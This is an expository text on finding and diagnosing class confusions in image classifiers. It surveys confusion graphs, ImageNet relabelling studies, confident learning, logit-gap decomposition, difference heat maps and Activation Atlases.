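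Boys, girls, babies, men and women formed another group. The 31 people who labelled these images for Fröhlich and colleagues saw about a third of them twice, and gave the same label again only 83% of the time. They confused boys, girls and babies with one another much as the network did, though less often. The network also labelled many women as girls, which the participants rarely did. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that the network may associate women with bikinis, because many photographs of women in the dataset show them wearing one, but they did not test this.

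A confusion at an early layer is harder to interpret in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, than in ResNet-50. ResNet-50's layers became steadily better at separating classes during training. In the vision transformer, the accuracy of probes on the early layers first rose and then fell, even as the later layers kept improving. A pair may therefore become more confusable at an early layer of a transformer as a normal part of training.

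Training probes on four layers at fifteen points in the network's training took Fröhlich and colleagues about 21 hours on an NVIDIA A100 processor, or about 7 hours when they stopped training each probe once it no longer improved. For finding flaws in a dataset, they recommend probing only the finished network, at several layers, which takes a small fraction of that time. The results barely changed when they trained the probes from five random starting points, so the probes are stable, but a second network trained on the same data might still confuse different classes.

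### From pairs to groups

Confusions often involve more than two classes, and a developer who corrects only oak and maple may leave the same problem in willow. GRAPHIC's arrows between classes form a directed graph, where the arrow from class i to class j is weighted by the confusion rate C(i, j). The graph omits the diagonal entries C(i, i). Network scientists call the groups in such a graph communities.

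Modularity measures how good a division into groups is. It compares the confusion inside the groups with the amount expected if the arrows kept their totals but ignored the groups:

Q = (1 / t) × sum over all i, j in the same group of [C(i, j) − out(i) × in(j) / t]

Here out(i) is the total weight of the arrows leaving class i, in(j) is the total weight of those arriving at class j, and t is the total weight of all arrows in the graph. An algorithm searches for the division with the highest Q, so nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance.

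For example, a model with four classes might mistake 18% of woks for frying pans and 6% of frying pans for woks, and confuse violins and cellos at a rate of 10% in each direction. If each of the eight rates between kitchenware and instruments is 1%, the total t is 0.52. Confusion inside the kitchenware group is 0.24, against an expected 0.28 × 0.28 / 0.52 = 0.15. Confusion inside the instrument group is 0.20, against an expected 0.11. Adding the two differences and dividing by t gives Q = 0.34. Grouping woks with violins and frying pans with cellos would give Q = −0.40. Fröhlich and colleagues treat values above 0.3 as evidence of real groups.

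Jin, Dou and colleagues (2017) had earlier built a similar graph from the model's scores in *Confusion Graph*. For each test image, they took the five highest-scoring classes, rescaled their scores to sum to one and added each wrong class's score to its link with the labelled class. For example, using three classes instead of five, a photograph labelled cat might score 0.5 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for deer. Rescaling gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, so the link between cat and dog gains 0.25 and the link between cat and deer gains 0.125. After processing every image, they deleted the weakest links and ran a community-detection algorithm on the rest.

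On CIFAR-100, Jin and colleagues gave four reasons why classes from different official categories ended up in the same group. Snakes and worms have a similar shape. Otters, sharks, turtles and several other animals appear against water. Forests and various trees share colours and textures. Beds, televisions and keyboards look nothing alike, but they appear in the same rooms. Jin and colleagues based these explanations on looking at the groups, and ran no test like the one with the recoloured trees.

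Jin and colleagues' links have no direction, and Fröhlich and colleagues argue that this hid two of the clearest clues. In the 2017 graph, flatfish are grouped with the other water animals, and their weak link to "man" is missing. The confusion between maples and oaks is hard to distinguish from the general resemblance among trees, because the graph combines the strong direction of confusion with the weak one. However, the 2017 method needs no probes and accounts for near misses, so it is an easy way to take a first look at the output layer.

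To test whether the groups marked real weaknesses, Jin and colleagues trained a small extra classifier for each of ten groups of three ImageNet classes. With AlexNet, a network from 2012, the error rate on those classes fell by 1.5 percentage points on average. With the deeper VGG-16 it fell by 3.5 points, and the gains were larger in groups with higher modularity. But each test used only 150 images, so 1.5 points is about two images. The extra classifier took over whenever one of its classes was among the network's top three predictions, and it could choose only among its own three classes. It would therefore have changed some correct predictions for other classes into wrong ones, but the tests could not measure this because they included no images from other classes.

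Groups can also help to find wrong labels. If an image is labelled "hen" but the network's top predictions are all vehicles, a labelling mistake is more likely than a confusion. Jin and colleagues searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for confident predictions outside the labelled class's group. They claim that checking about 3% of the images finds almost all the wrong labels. Their strictest search flagged about 3%, and 137 of those labels were wrong. A looser search flagged 13% and found 383 wrong labels, so the strictest search found little more than a third of the errors they eventually confirmed. The claim holds only if ImageNet's labels are 99.7% accurate, as its creators reported, but the 383 errors are evidence against that figure.

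Groups of confusable classes can contain smaller groups. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, reordered the rows and columns of ImageNet confusion matrices so that similar classes were next to each other. More than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural objects such as plants and animals and one for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. If the blocks were equal in size and errors were spread at random, only about half would fall inside them. Each block contained smaller blocks that held most of its errors. *Visual Confusion Label Tree For Image Classification* (2019) extended the confusion graph by detecting communities at several levels and arranging them in a tree.

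The few errors outside the blocks may be the most useful to a developer. Alsallakh and colleagues call the cells containing these errors block outliers and recommend inspecting them because they link classes that seem unrelated. A confusion between a dog and a device, unlike one between two dog breeds, suggests something odd about the images or the labels.

Broad groups in the hierarchy also appear to develop before finer ones. In *Understanding the Error Structure as a Key to Regularize Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), the same researchers trained linear classifiers on individual layers, as GRAPHIC did later. Early layers could separate only the broad groups, and deeper layers separated finer ones. The broad groups also emerged first during training. Fröhlich and colleagues saw natural and man-made classes separate after one epoch. But in their control, dividing the classes at random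 into two groups of the same sizes still gave an assortativity (a measure, with a maximum of 1, of how far confusions stay within groups) of about 0.3, so part of the apparent structure comes from having two large groups.

Alsallakh and colleagues then made AlexNet learn the hierarchy explicitly by training some of its earlier layers to recognise broad groups. They report that the modified network misclassified over 20% fewer images than the original. That was a large gain for a 2012 design, but the method has not proved to work in general. A later literature review, *Hierarchy in Vision Models*, also reports that vision models learn hierarchies naturally, but concludes that training objectives based on a hierarchy never outperform ordinary ones.

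### Closeness and confusion

Two classes can produce similar activity inside a network without the model confusing them. Suppose violins and cellos activate every neuron equally often except one, which fires on every violin and no cello. DeepInspect's distance between the two classes would be 1, which is very small for a network with thousands of neurons, but that one neuron is enough to separate them perfectly.

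Two classes can also be far apart by this measure and still be hard to tell apart. Suppose 900 neurons always fire together, on 60% of the images of one class and 50% of the images of another, and all the other neurons are uninformative. The distance is √(900 × 0.1²) = 3, three times as large as for the violins and cellos. But the 900 neurons carry no more information than one neuron, and the best guess from them is right only 55% of the time. DeepInspect records how often each neuron fires but not which neurons fire together, so it would rank these two pairs in the wrong order.

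Comparing weight vectors can also identify pairs of classes that the model doesn't confuse. Nearly identical weights keep two logits close together, but a model that always scores woks 0.1 points higher for "wok" than for "frying pan" will never mistake a wok for a frying pan.

On COCO, the closeness of two classes in the network may largely reflect how often the objects appear together. DeepInspect's distances had a moderate rank correlation with the true confusion scores, −0.55, in the expected direction. Their correlation with how often two labels occurred in the same image had a magnitude of 0.96. The difference is large, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second used training images and sampling error in the confusion scores would weaken the first. There were exceptions, such as toilet and sink, which often appear together but were far apart in the network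 because the dataset also has plenty of images of each alone.

The way DeepInspect forms its classes could produce much of this effect. When a model predicts both "keyboard" and "mouse" for a photograph, the photograph counts towards both classes, and the more photographs they share, the closer their probabilities must be. On COCO, a confusion is also defined as predicting both when only one is present. A developer could therefore try counting how often the model predicts two labels together, without looking at any neurons. Tian and colleagues compared DeepInspect with weight vectors and random selection but not with this count, so it's unclear how much examining neurons adds on datasets like COCO. The problem doesn't arise on CIFAR-100, where each image has one predicted class, and DeepInspect still did well there.

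GRAPHIC avoids the question of similarity because its probes make real errors on labelled images. However, these are the probes' errors, and the network may correct them in later layers, as it mostly did with the flatfish. Only confusions that remain in the output affect the model's users.

Someone without labels can still use the distances to decide which images to label first. If wok and frying pan are among the closest pairs, labelling 100 of the images that the model classifies as "wok" estimates the share that are really frying pans. This share is not the confusion rate, because the sample leaves out woks that the model classified as something else. It also depends on the mix of classes, which is the right one here because the images come from the setting where the model will run.

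## Which confusions are real model failures

When a prediction differs from the label, either can be wrong. A developer who counts every such case as a model error may train the model to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from ImageNet. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed the remaining errors of two strong models by hand. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, automated that review and applied it to 962 models.

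### Eight causes of a disagreement

A prediction and a label can disagree for at least eight reasons:

1. Overlapping definitions. ImageNet has a class for "tusker", meaning an animal with tusks, and another for "African elephant". Peychev and colleagues count every African elephant as a tusker, so "tusker" is a correct prediction for one. They do not accept the reverse, because a tusker may be a boar.
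2. Several valid objects. A photograph labelled "ox" also shows a barn and a fence, which are both ImageNet classes. A random crop taken during training may show only the fence.
3. A wrong label. A photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that evolved to look almost the same. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, settled the matter by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.
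4. A fine-grained distinction. A model predicts "cornet" for a French horn. Both are brass instruments, and a person with no musical training might make the same mistake.
5. An object outside the label list. A photograph labelled "syringe" also shows a chinchilla, for which ImageNet has no class, and the model predicts "hamster".
6. An untypical instance. A model predicts "perfume" for an unusual whistle.
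7. A spurious feature. A photograph shows a mouse, a desk and a monitor, and the model predicts "desktop computer" although no computer is visible.
8. An unexplained failure. None of the other causes fits, as when a model predicts "spaniel" for a plain photograph of a wok.

In the first three cases the model may be right. Some classes overlap completely, such as ImageNet's "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A model that guessed between those two would confuse them about half the time, and there would be nothing to repair. A low confusion rate would be more surprising, though Peychev and colleagues note that accurate models do learn to pick the expected one of two equivalent classes by exploiting patterns in the labelling.

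Whether a prediction is an error can also depend on who defines the classes. Vasudevan and colleagues treated weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets as a single class because the validation images overlap heavily. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used an expert's labels that separate the four. Calling a polecat a mink is correct under the first scheme and wrong under the second, so a developer has to settle the class definitions before counting errors.

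### Reviewing every error by hand

Vasudevan and colleagues first studied ViT-3B, a vision transformer with about three billion parameters. Its top prediction matched the original label on 89.5% of ImageNet's validation images. Earlier researchers had produced multi-label annotations for 20,000 of those images, under which a prediction is correct if it matches any class validly present. By this measure, ViT-3B scored 96.3% and made 676 apparent mistakes.

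Five reviewers examined the model's apparent mistakes. All five looked at each of the 221 predictions that nobody had judged before because no earlier model had made them. They saw the image, the prediction, its softmax score and the existing labels, and they could browse other validation images to see where a class's boundaries lay. When they disagreed, those in the minority argued their case before a final vote. One image showed a yellow car with no other sign of being a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis, found the same car model and licence plate design, and accepted "taxi" as correct.

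The panel found that the model was right or the label was wrong in 140 of the 221 new cases. A second review of all the images brought the total to 298 of the 676 predictions (44%) that were correct, unclear or made on images with problematic labels, leaving 378 real mistakes. The proportions were similar for ImageNetV2, a newer test set, where the panel dismissed 47 of 100 sampled errors, and for Greedy Soups, a slightly more accurate model, where it dismissed 92 of 198 new ones.

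The reviewers saw each prediction before they judged it, which may have made them more likely to accept it. They also looked only at images where a model disagreed with the labels. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that this approach cannot uncover a wrong label when the models predict the same wrong label.

Of the 378 real mistakes, the panel classed 64% as fine-grained, 14% as involving an object outside the list, 14% as spurious and 8% as untypical instances. It separately rated a mistake as "major" if someone who knew the class definitions would find it obviously wrong, such as labeling pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". ViT-3B made 155 major mistakes, about 41% of the 378.

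Vasudevan and colleagues then ran three more models on those 155 images and kept the 68 on which at least three of the four models made a major mistake. They call this set ImageNet-M. The best model they tested, a fine-tuned version of CoCa, got 42 of the 68 right in 2022. The set is small enough for a developer to look at every error on it.

The 378 mistakes in the review contained 481 confusions between classes (an image with several valid labels can contribute more than one), and most of the confused pairs occurred only once or twice. The two most frequent pairs, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri, occurred five times each. Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that better data for a few classes would not remove many of this model's errors. However, the test had only about 20 images per class, so five confusions between two classes is roughly one in eight of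 their images. A pair that contributes little to the total error of a model this accurate can still be confused often enough to matter to someone who needs those two classes.

### Sorting errors by program

A manual review takes a trained panel, and two panels may judge the same error differently. Peychev and colleagues' program checks the possible causes in a fixed order, from the least severe to the most, and stops at the first that fits:

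1. Overlap. It accepts a prediction that is equivalent to the labelled class or broader than it, using Vasudevan and colleagues' list.
2. Several objects. It accepts any class in the multi-label annotation, which also includes the panel's corrections.
3. Fine-grained. It checks whether the prediction and a valid label belong to the same superclass. Peychev and colleagues made 161 of these groups by hand, putting together classes that an untrained person could confuse. Each holds between 2 and 31 classes, and 74 classes belong to none.
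4. Outside the list. It finds the ten most similar training images. If any has a label from the predicted class's superclass, the photograph probably shows something like the prediction. The program then uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose the best name from a set that includes names outside ImageNet. If the best name is not an ImageNet class, this is the cause.
5. Untypical instance. It looks the image up among those the panel had marked as untypical.
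6. Spurious feature. It checks whether the prediction and a valid label form one of 1,019 pairs of classes that appear together in other ImageNet photographs.
7. Everything left over is a severe, unexplained failure.

Fine-grained confusions made up as much as 88% of a model's errors on the 410 organism classes, but no more than 50% on the 522 artefact classes. Artefacts had more errors from spurious features, up to 15% in the strongest models, and more from objects outside the list of classes. Peychev and colleagues suggest that photographs of artefacts are often cluttered with other things. The rest of the photograph therefore deserves more attention when a model confuses two kitchen utensils than when it confuses two breeds of dog.

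The main finding is that severe failures fall faster than errors in general as models become more accurate. For artefacts, the decline was about three times as steep once a model passed 93% multi-label accuracy. For the best models, the program explained up to 85% of the errors that remained after the first two steps.

How much this means depends on the rule that assigns each error the mildest of its possible causes. The panel's verdicts on ViT-3B provide a test of the rule. Each row below shows how the program sorted the errors that the panel put in one category.

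| Panel's category | Errors | Fine-grained | Outside the list | Untypical | Spurious | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 192 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Outside the list | 54 | 9 | 20 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| Untypical | 30 | 13 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Spurious | 52 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 23 |

The program explained 316 of the 378 errors and matched the panel's choice on 231 of those, or 73%. That is only slightly better than calling all 316 "fine-grained", which would have matched the panel on 217, or 69%. Peychev and colleagues re-examined the 85 disagreements and found the panel's choice clearly better in only 32, though they were judging their own program.

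The program does worst on spurious features, which are often what a developer most wants to find. Of the 52 errors that the panel called spurious, the program recognised 7, gave 22 a milder cause and left 23 unexplained. It never classes a confusion as spurious if the two classes share a superclass, whatever the model relies on. If maple and oak shared a superclass, the program would label their confusion fine-grained, and developers would have no prompt to look at the colour of the leaves. Even when the program reports a spurious feature, it has found only that two classes tend to appear together, not that one caused the error.

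The rule also treats some obvious mistakes as minor. The program sorted 105 of ViT-3B's errors as untypical, spurious or unexplained, but the panel found 155 major mistakes, so at least 50 of those must be among the errors the program treats as minor. The fall in severe failures therefore shows that better models' errors are increasingly confusions between similar things, but not that the errors people find obvious disappear at the same rate. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 36% of Greedy Soups' mistakes were major, against 41% for ViT-3B. That difference could be due to chance, though two models of similar accuracy are a weak test of a trend measured over 962 models.

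The program is useful for comparing many models, where consistent rules matter more than how any one image is classified. But an error being classified as "fine-grained" is a poor reason to stop investigating that pair of classes.

### Estimating how often labels are wrong

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang's *Confident Learning* (2019) describes a method that searches the whole dataset for wrong labels, which neither the panel nor the program does. It estimates how often images of each class are mislabelled as each other class. The method requires a model's probabilities for images the model did not train on, which a developer can get by splitting the data into parts and holding out each part in turn.

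The method first sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class on images with that label. An image counts as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If an image reaches the thresholds of two classes, the method assigns it to the more probable one, and if it reaches none, the method leaves it out.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.70 for wok and 0.80 for frying pan. An image labelled "wok" with a probability of 0.85 for frying pan counts as a probable labelling mistake. Another image labelled "wok", with 0.60 for frying pan and 0.40 for wok, reaches neither threshold. An ordinary confusion matrix would count both as errors. Over 300 images, the counts might be:

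| Given label | Likely wok | Likely frying pan | Left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 72 | 8 | 20 | 100 |
| Frying pan | 4 | 156 | 40 | 200 |

The method then scales up each row to make up for the images it left out. The first row becomes 90 and 10, and the second becomes 5 and 195. This gives an estimated 205 real frying pans, of which 10 (4.9%) are labeled "wok", and 95 real woks, of which 5 (5.3%) are labeled "frying pan". The 8 and 4 images in the off-diagonal cells are the ones to look at first.

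Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the estimate is exact under certain conditions, including that the model's probabilities are ideal. Real models' probabilities are not ideal, and the danger is greatest when a model has learned the annotators' own confusion. If annotators label every deep frying pan a wok in both the training and test images, the model will learn to do the same. It might give "wok" a probability of 0.9 on a deep frying pan labelled "wok". Confident learning would then count the label as correct, and 30 such images would add nothing to the estimated error.

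Kisel and colleagues' data suggest that this happens often on ImageNet. Trained annotators relabeled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes and rejected the original label on 2,972 images that did show at least one ImageNet class. The accuracy figures imply that EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, predicted the rejected label, or an equivalent one, on about 1,800 of these images, or 61%. GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, did so on about 38%. Some of the mistakes EVA-02 shares with the labels must come from real resemblance between classes, since GPT-4o makes them too, but the gap suggests that EVA-02 learned many of them from the labels.

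The weasel family is a clearer case, although there are few images. The expert found 65 domestic ferrets among 159 photographs, and ImageNet's labels put 40 of those ferrets in the matching class. EVA-02 recognised 39 of the 65. GPT-4o recognised all 65 but only 5 of the 28 polecats, so a second model can avoid one confusion and introduce another.

### What relabelling ImageNet has changed

Peychev and colleagues report that an earlier audit put the error rate of ImageNet's validation labels at over 5.8%. That audit used confident learning to pick out suspect labels and crowd workers to check them. Volkov and colleagues had annotators relabel all 50,000 images and put the error rate at about 12%. Their figure includes the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class and the 8.3% that show at least one ImageNet class but not the labeled one.

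Volkov and colleagues also found several valid classes in 33.3% of the images, compared with 11% to 22% in four earlier efforts. Much of the increase comes from how thoroughly the annotators searched. At first they labelled every object they could find, including some only a few dozen pixels wide. The researchers later limited the task to objects that a viewer notices immediately. Even so, one photograph originally labelled "computer mouse" now has eight labels, including "space bar" and "window shade". When images have more valid labels, more predictions count as correct, so error counts from different relabelling efforts are not comparable.

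The new labels raised accuracy much more for some kinds of model than for others. The table shows the percentage of images each model classified correctly, excluding images with no valid class. The last column covers only images with one valid class and a wrong original label.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | New labels, where the original was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 46.1 |
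| Qwen3-VL | 71.0 | 77.0 | 45.7 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7 | 89.0 | 42.6 |
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 35.6 |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are multimodal language models, and SigLIP2-g was trained on images paired with text. EVA-02 has the highest accuracy overall but the lowest on images whose original label was wrong, which would be expected if it had learned ImageNet's labelling mistakes.

Relabelling barely changed EVA-02's score, but it changed which images counted as errors. On Kisel and colleagues' 31,250 images, the model made about 3,080 errors under the original labels and 3,110 under the new ones, but only about 1,310 images were errors under both. About 1,770 of the original errors became correct under the new labels, and about 1,800 predictions that had counted as correct became errors. Vasudevan and colleagues could find only the first kind of change, which is why their review made the models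 look better.

The new labels are not final. Kisel and colleagues showed annotators the images where they had rejected the original label again, along with unattributed suggestions that included GPT-4o's. Where GPT-4o disagreed with the first relabelling, the annotators adopted or added its answer about half the time. They judged the first relabelling completely wrong for 50.6% of the disputed images with a single new label. Some of the 1,800 exposed errors may therefore be correct predictions, and a second check of the full set was still under way when Volkov and colleagues published. The two 2026 studies also come from the same group in Prague, so neither independently confirms the other.

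Classes that an image classifier confuses are also harder for a multimodal model to tell apart. Kisel and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the original label from four options for each of 625 images. It succeeded 99.6% of the time when the wrong options were random, but 90.7% of the time when they came from EVA-02's confusion matrix, excluding any that were valid for the image. Because the two models are very different, this suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the images or the labels.

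Newer test sets also have labelling problems. Volkov and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer for an image, that answer conflicted with the label 4.7% of the time in the relabelled ImageNet and 11.2% of the time in ImageNetV2. If the two models are equally reliable on both sets, several hundred of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong or incomplete. A developer who collects new photographs to measure a pair more precisely should also check the photographs' labels.

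Multi-label scoring can also be too lenient on a pair. If a photograph shows a wok and a frying pan, "frying pan" counts as correct even if the model would give the same answer for the wok alone. To address this, Volkov and colleagues cropped each object with as much of its surroundings as possible while excluding any other labelled object. On 38,628 such crops, EVA-02's accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 91.4% on whole images. Part of the drop may come from the unusual framing, but the crops show which object the model is getting wrong.

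A developer can relabel the images for a single pair by hand, as long as they check the correct predictions as well as the errors. In the wok matrix, the model classified 18 of 100 woks as frying pans and 12 of 200 frying pans as woks. Suppose that 5 of the 18 photographs show both objects and 3 show only a frying pan, and that 4 of the 78 images both labelled and classified as woks really show a frying pan. That leaves 93 real woks, of which the model misclassified 10 as frying pans, so the rate falls from 18% to 11%. There are now 207 frying pans, of which the model classified 16 as woks, so the rate in that direction rises from 6% to 8%. It would have stayed at 6% if the developer had checked only the errors.

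## Comparing the neurons of two confused classes

Once a developer has corrected the labels for a pair of classes, the remaining errors come from the model, and the next step is to find the hidden units that contribute to them. The formula for the gap between the two logits already shows how much each unit in the last hidden layer contributes to that gap.

### Splitting the gap between two logits

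Each unit contributes its activation times the difference between its two weights. With the gap measured as wok minus frying pan, a positive contribution favours "wok" and a negative one favours "frying pan". Suppose a network has three hidden units and equal constants for the two classes, and a photograph of a wok produces these values:

| Unit | Activation | Weight difference (wok minus pan) | Contribution |
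|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | +0.4 |

The model scores "wok" 0.4 higher than "frying pan". If the developer sets A's activation to zero, the gap becomes −0.8 and the answer changes to "frying pan", unless a third class scores higher than both. B has the largest weight difference, so a ranking by weights alone would put it first, but A matters more for this photograph because it is twice as active.

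One photograph may be unusual, so the developer averages each contribution over all the confused images. It helps to do the same for the woks that the model gets right:

| Unit | Mean contribution, correctly classified woks | Mean contribution, woks mistaken for pans | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.20 | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| B | −0.90 | −0.99 | −0.09 |
| C | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Total | +0.40 | −0.29 | −0.69 |

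Most of the change between the recognised and the confused woks comes from A, which is half as active on the confused images. B pushes hardest towards "frying pan" on the confused images, but it pushes almost as hard on the woks that the model recognises. The developer should therefore look for something that the confused woks lack, rather than for something pan-like in them. An average can also merge two different causes, so it helps to check whether the same units dominate in most of the individual images.

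Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) calculated this score in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* for the ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. For each image, they found the unit that most favoured the predicted class over the labelled one and set it to zero. This changed the prediction to the labelled class for 5,673 images, or 26% of the errors.

The last layer of their network used only about 39 of the 2,048 hidden units for each class. An ordinary last layer uses all of them, so a list of its top units can be misleading. When Wong and colleagues restricted an ordinary ResNet-50 to the ten units with the largest weights for each class, its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. With only the remaining units, it reached 55.2%, so those units held nearly as much information as the top ten. With a sparse last layer, trained to use few units, accuracy was 72.2%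 for the full network, 69.8% with only the top ten units, and 10.8% with only the rest.

A sparse layer therefore makes a short list of units more trustworthy, but it lowers accuracy by about two points. It also changes the classifier, so the developer has to check that the new one still confuses the pair being studied.

In the sparse networks, classes that shared more units were confused more often. The network mistook piers and suspension bridges for each other at rates of 16% and 24%, and Wong and colleagues suggest inspecting the units shared by the two classes to find out why. Shared units can explain why both classes score highly on an image, but they explain which one scores higher only if their weights for the two classes differ.

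For units in earlier layers, the split is no longer exact, since later layers transform their activations. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, estimated the contributions by experiment. They switched off a random 5% of the 22,720 filters in a ResNet-50, recorded the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival, and repeated this 100,000 times. A linear regression then gave each filter a score for each image. On new random selections, the sum of the scores correlated at 0.65 with the actual gap, compared with 0.34 for scores obtained by switching off one filter at a time.

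Shah and colleagues could correct every misclassified ImageNet validation image by switching off a separate set of filters for each, with a median loss of overall accuracy of at most 0.2%. In one case, switching off three filters changed a wrong answer of "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". These corrections are weak evidence that the filters caused the errors, because with 22,720 filters to choose from, some small set will probably reverse almost any close decision.

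### Finding out what a unit responds to

A score identifies a unit but not what it detects. The usual way to find out is to look at the images that activate the unit most. These should come from both classes. The wok images that most activate a unit may all show a stove, steam and a round metal body, and any of these could be the trigger. If the frying pan images that activate it show a stove but no steam, steam is less likely to be the trigger. Wong and colleagues chose images this way, three from each of two classes, when they asked people to describe what a unit responded to.

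*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes another way, which is to generate an image. An algorithm starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase the unit's activation. The result lacks the incidental details of real photographs, such as stoves and kitchens, but it is often an odd mix of textures that people struggle to name.

Wong and colleagues tested whether such generated images help to explain errors. They took 1,330 of the misclassified photographs that the network classified correctly after one unit was removed. They showed annotators each photograph with two generated images, one for the unit that most supported the correct class and one for either the unit behind the error or, as a control, a random unit. The annotators, who did not know either class, judged that the pattern behind the error was present in 71% of the photographs, compared with 17% for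 a random unit's pattern. In 60% of cases, they thought the pattern behind the error matched the photograph better than the pattern for the correct class did.

So in many of these errors the unit responded to something that people could also see. However, Wong and colleagues used a network trained to resist adversarial images, because generated images for standard networks are often hard to interpret. The test also left out the three quarters of errors that involve more than one unit.

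### Heat maps of the difference

A heat map shows which parts of an image support a class. When a network averages its last feature maps and has a linear last layer, each position in those maps makes its own contribution to each logit. Suppose the model mistakes a photograph of a wok for a frying pan, and the contributions from different areas are:

| Area | To "wok" | To "frying pan" | Difference (wok minus pan) |
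|---|---|---|---|
| Metal body | 1.5 | 1.4 | +0.1 |
| Handle | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Stove | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 2.2 | 2.6 | −0.4 |

When the model mislabels a wok as a frying pan, the heat maps for both classes would be brightest on the metal body, so neither would explain the error. A map of the difference between them is brightest on the handle, which is the part that led the model to the wrong label. Making this map requires only subtracting one heat map from the other.

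Explanations of a single class can also mislead for a mathematical reason. Adding 5 to unit A's weight for every class would not change any probability, but it would make A look like strong evidence for both "frying pan" and "spaniel". Only differences between classes avoid this ambiguity, because the added 5 cancels out.

*EXP-CAM* (2025) explains only the predicted class, by finding a small part of an image that is enough to preserve the model's prediction and confidence. When a classifier called a wooden toilet seat a paint brush, 1% to 2% of the pixels were enough. This locates the evidence for "paint brush" but does not show whether the network also found evidence for "toilet seat", in those pixels or elsewhere in the image.

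Difference maps are coarse because the last feature maps of a standard ResNet-50 have only 7 by 7 positions. The activations at each position depend on a large area of the photograph, so a bright spot on the handle may partly reflect what surrounds the handle.

### The Activation Atlas

A heat map covers one photograph. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Shan Carter and colleagues at Google and OpenAI, compared classes across a whole dataset. They built an atlas of a layer of InceptionV1 in five steps:

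1. Run a million ImageNet training images through the network and record the layer's activations at one random position in each image, avoiding the edges. Each record is a list of perhaps 512 numbers.
2. Arrange the million lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. An algorithm called UMAP does this.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the activations in each cell.
4. Generate an image for each average, in the same way as for a single unit.
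5. Estimate how much each cell supports each class. This means multiplying each activation by the rate at which it raises the class's logit, adding up the products and averaging them over the cell.

The last step is an approximation except in the layer just before the logits, where the relationship is linear.

An atlas for a single class can mislead. In a middle layer, for example, the cells that supported "fireboat" showed windows, cranes and water. The windows strongly supported "fireboat", but they supported "streetcar" even more. Someone who looked only at the fireboat atlas would count windows as evidence for "fireboat", but they are evidence against it when the alternative is "streetcar". The backgrounds of water and buildings did more to separate the two classes.

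To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues kept the activations that contributed strongly to them. They positioned each activation horizontally by the difference in its support for the two classes, and grouped similar activations vertically. Activations near the left or right edge therefore favor one class, while those in the middle support both about equally.

For "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the snorkel side contained clear tubes and the scuba side contained something round, shiny and metallic. The metallic pattern also strongly supported "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks.

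In a comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", a pattern on the shark side looked like a baseball. The same detector appeared to respond both to a ball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the top prediction to "great white shark". Enlarging the ball changed it again, to "baseball".

For "frying pan" and "wok", the difference was in the food. Something like noodles appeared on the wok side, and it also strongly supported "carbonara". Pasting noodles onto a photograph of a frying pan lowered the "frying pan" score, but by less than the earlier patches had lowered the scores for the original classes in their photographs. This fits the map, where the noodles were closer to the middle. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying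 pans, which could be checked by counting them.

They then tried ten patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the prediction to the intended class in about two in five images, or half with the best size and corner. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the predictions were not changing just because the patch covered the original object.

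These results come from one network, and Carter and colleagues warn that many comparisons reveal no such patch. They also started from pairs of related classes, not from a confusion matrix. Hardly any photographs of whales contain baseballs, so the baseball shows that the network's criteria for a shark are too loose, but not why it misclassifies real whales. A developer who finds a suspicious pattern in an atlas should check whether the confused images activate it.

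An atlas takes several minutes to several hours to compute, and 100,000 activations are often enough. Its layout depends on the settings of the mapping algorithm, and similar features appear in different places in the atlases of different layers. Two atlases are also hard to compare, so the method is poorly suited to checking what a repair has changed.

### Why one unit responds to several things

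Some units respond to different things that look alike, such as baseball stitching and a shark's mouth. Others respond to things with no visible connection, and researchers call these units polysemantic. One widely held explanation is that a network has to represent many more features than it has units. Most features are absent from most photographs, so the network can store each feature as a combination of units, and these combinations can overlap with only occasional interference.

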